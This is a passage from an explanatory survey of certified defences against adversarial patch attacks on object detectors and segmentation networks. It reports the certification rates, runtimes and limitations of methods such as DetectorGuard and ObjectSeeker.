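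In Xiang and colleagues' comparison, DetectorGuard with YOLOR certified 32.7% of objects on PASCAL VOC against far patches, 25.1% against close patches and 12.0% against patches over the object. On COCO, it certified 13.7%, 8.0% and 3.0%. ObjectSeeker certified more objects in every case, even though its reported certificates also guarantee the correct category, which DetectorGuard cannot do.

The second network certifies only a third of the objects against a far patch, probably because it fails to recognise the others even without a patch. Xiang and Mittal count a patch as far if it lies at least eight features from the object, and the second network judges regions eight features wide, so a far patch should have almost no influence on the regions that contain the object. The network's small receptive fields make it hard to fool but also poor at recognising objects, much like the version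 of YOLOv2 with small late filters.

DetectorGuard takes hardly longer than the detector alone when it runs on two graphics processors, and about twice as long on one. It lowered AP by less than one point, but with YOLOv4 it raised a false alert on 4.0% of ordinary PASCAL VOC images. At that rate, a camera recording 30 frames per second would produce more than one false alert per second. An alert also indicates only that something may be wrong, not where the pedestrian is. Someone who only wants to make the car stop could put up a patch to trigger an alert.

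### Guarantees for segmentation

*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* also covers parts of the image, but a segmentation network has to label the covered pixels too, so the method first uses another network to fill them with plausible content. The method offers two guarantees.

With the stronger guarantee, the system gives the same label despite the patch as it would have given without one. In the simplest version, the method divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes five copies, each showing every fifth column and hiding the rest. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it affects at most two copies. If all five copies give a pixel the same label without a patch, at least three still agree under attack, and a majority vote keeps the label. On ADE20K, a varied collection of scenes, this approach certified 46% of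 pixels against a patch covering 0.5% of the image.

The weaker guarantee is only that an attack will be detected. The method makes copies of the image, each with a different strip covered, and compares the output for each copy with the ordinary output. At least one copy hides the whole patch, so if a pixel has the same label in every copy as in the original image, the patch cannot have changed that label. Otherwise the method raises an alert for that pixel. The method certified 63% of pixels for a patch twice as large, and it leaves the ordinary output unchanged, apart from false alerts.

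Certifying the 2,000 test images on five graphics processors took about 1.2 hours with the stronger guarantee and 2 hours with the weaker one. That is 2 to 4 seconds per image, far too slow for driving. The percentages cover patches at every position together, so they do not measure how much easier it is to protect a pixel from a distant patch. A certified label can also be wrong. If the network mistakes a pavement for a road without an attack, the certificate only guarantees that a patch cannot change that label.

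### What the certificates leave out

All three proofs assume a single patch of limited size. If posters stand on both sides of a pedestrian at body height, any single region that covers both also covers much of the pedestrian. Xiang and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker with pairs of masks against two patches of 0.5% each, and certified 51.7% of objects against far patches, 24.6% against close ones and 5.1% against patches over the object. They checked only one in 2,500 pairs of positions on 200 images, so these figures are estimates, not guarantees. The proofs also do not cover the whole-image perturbations of Xie and colleagues, which a mask could remove only by covering the entire image.

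The certificates for detectors cover attacks that hide objects but not attacks that create false detections. ObjectSeeker may make false detections easier to cause, because a false box that appears in only one masked copy of the image can end up in the output. A stricter confidence threshold for the copies reduces this risk. Xiang and Mittal suggest checking every box with a second, robust classifier, but they offer no proof that this works.

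A certified box can also be too large to be useful. A box around the entire image overlaps every object in it, so it satisfies the certificate if it has the right category. Xiang and colleagues therefore built a version that guarantees an IoU above 0.5 against far patches. With YOLOR, it certified 48.3% of objects on PASCAL VOC and 37.8% on COCO. This guarantee is more relevant for a car that has to steer around a pedestrian, but they did not extend it to patches close to or over the object.

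The procedure also needs the true boxes and an image without a patch, so researchers can only run it on labelled test images. A car that uses ObjectSeeker has the same protection on the road, but it cannot determine which pedestrians ahead the guarantee covers.
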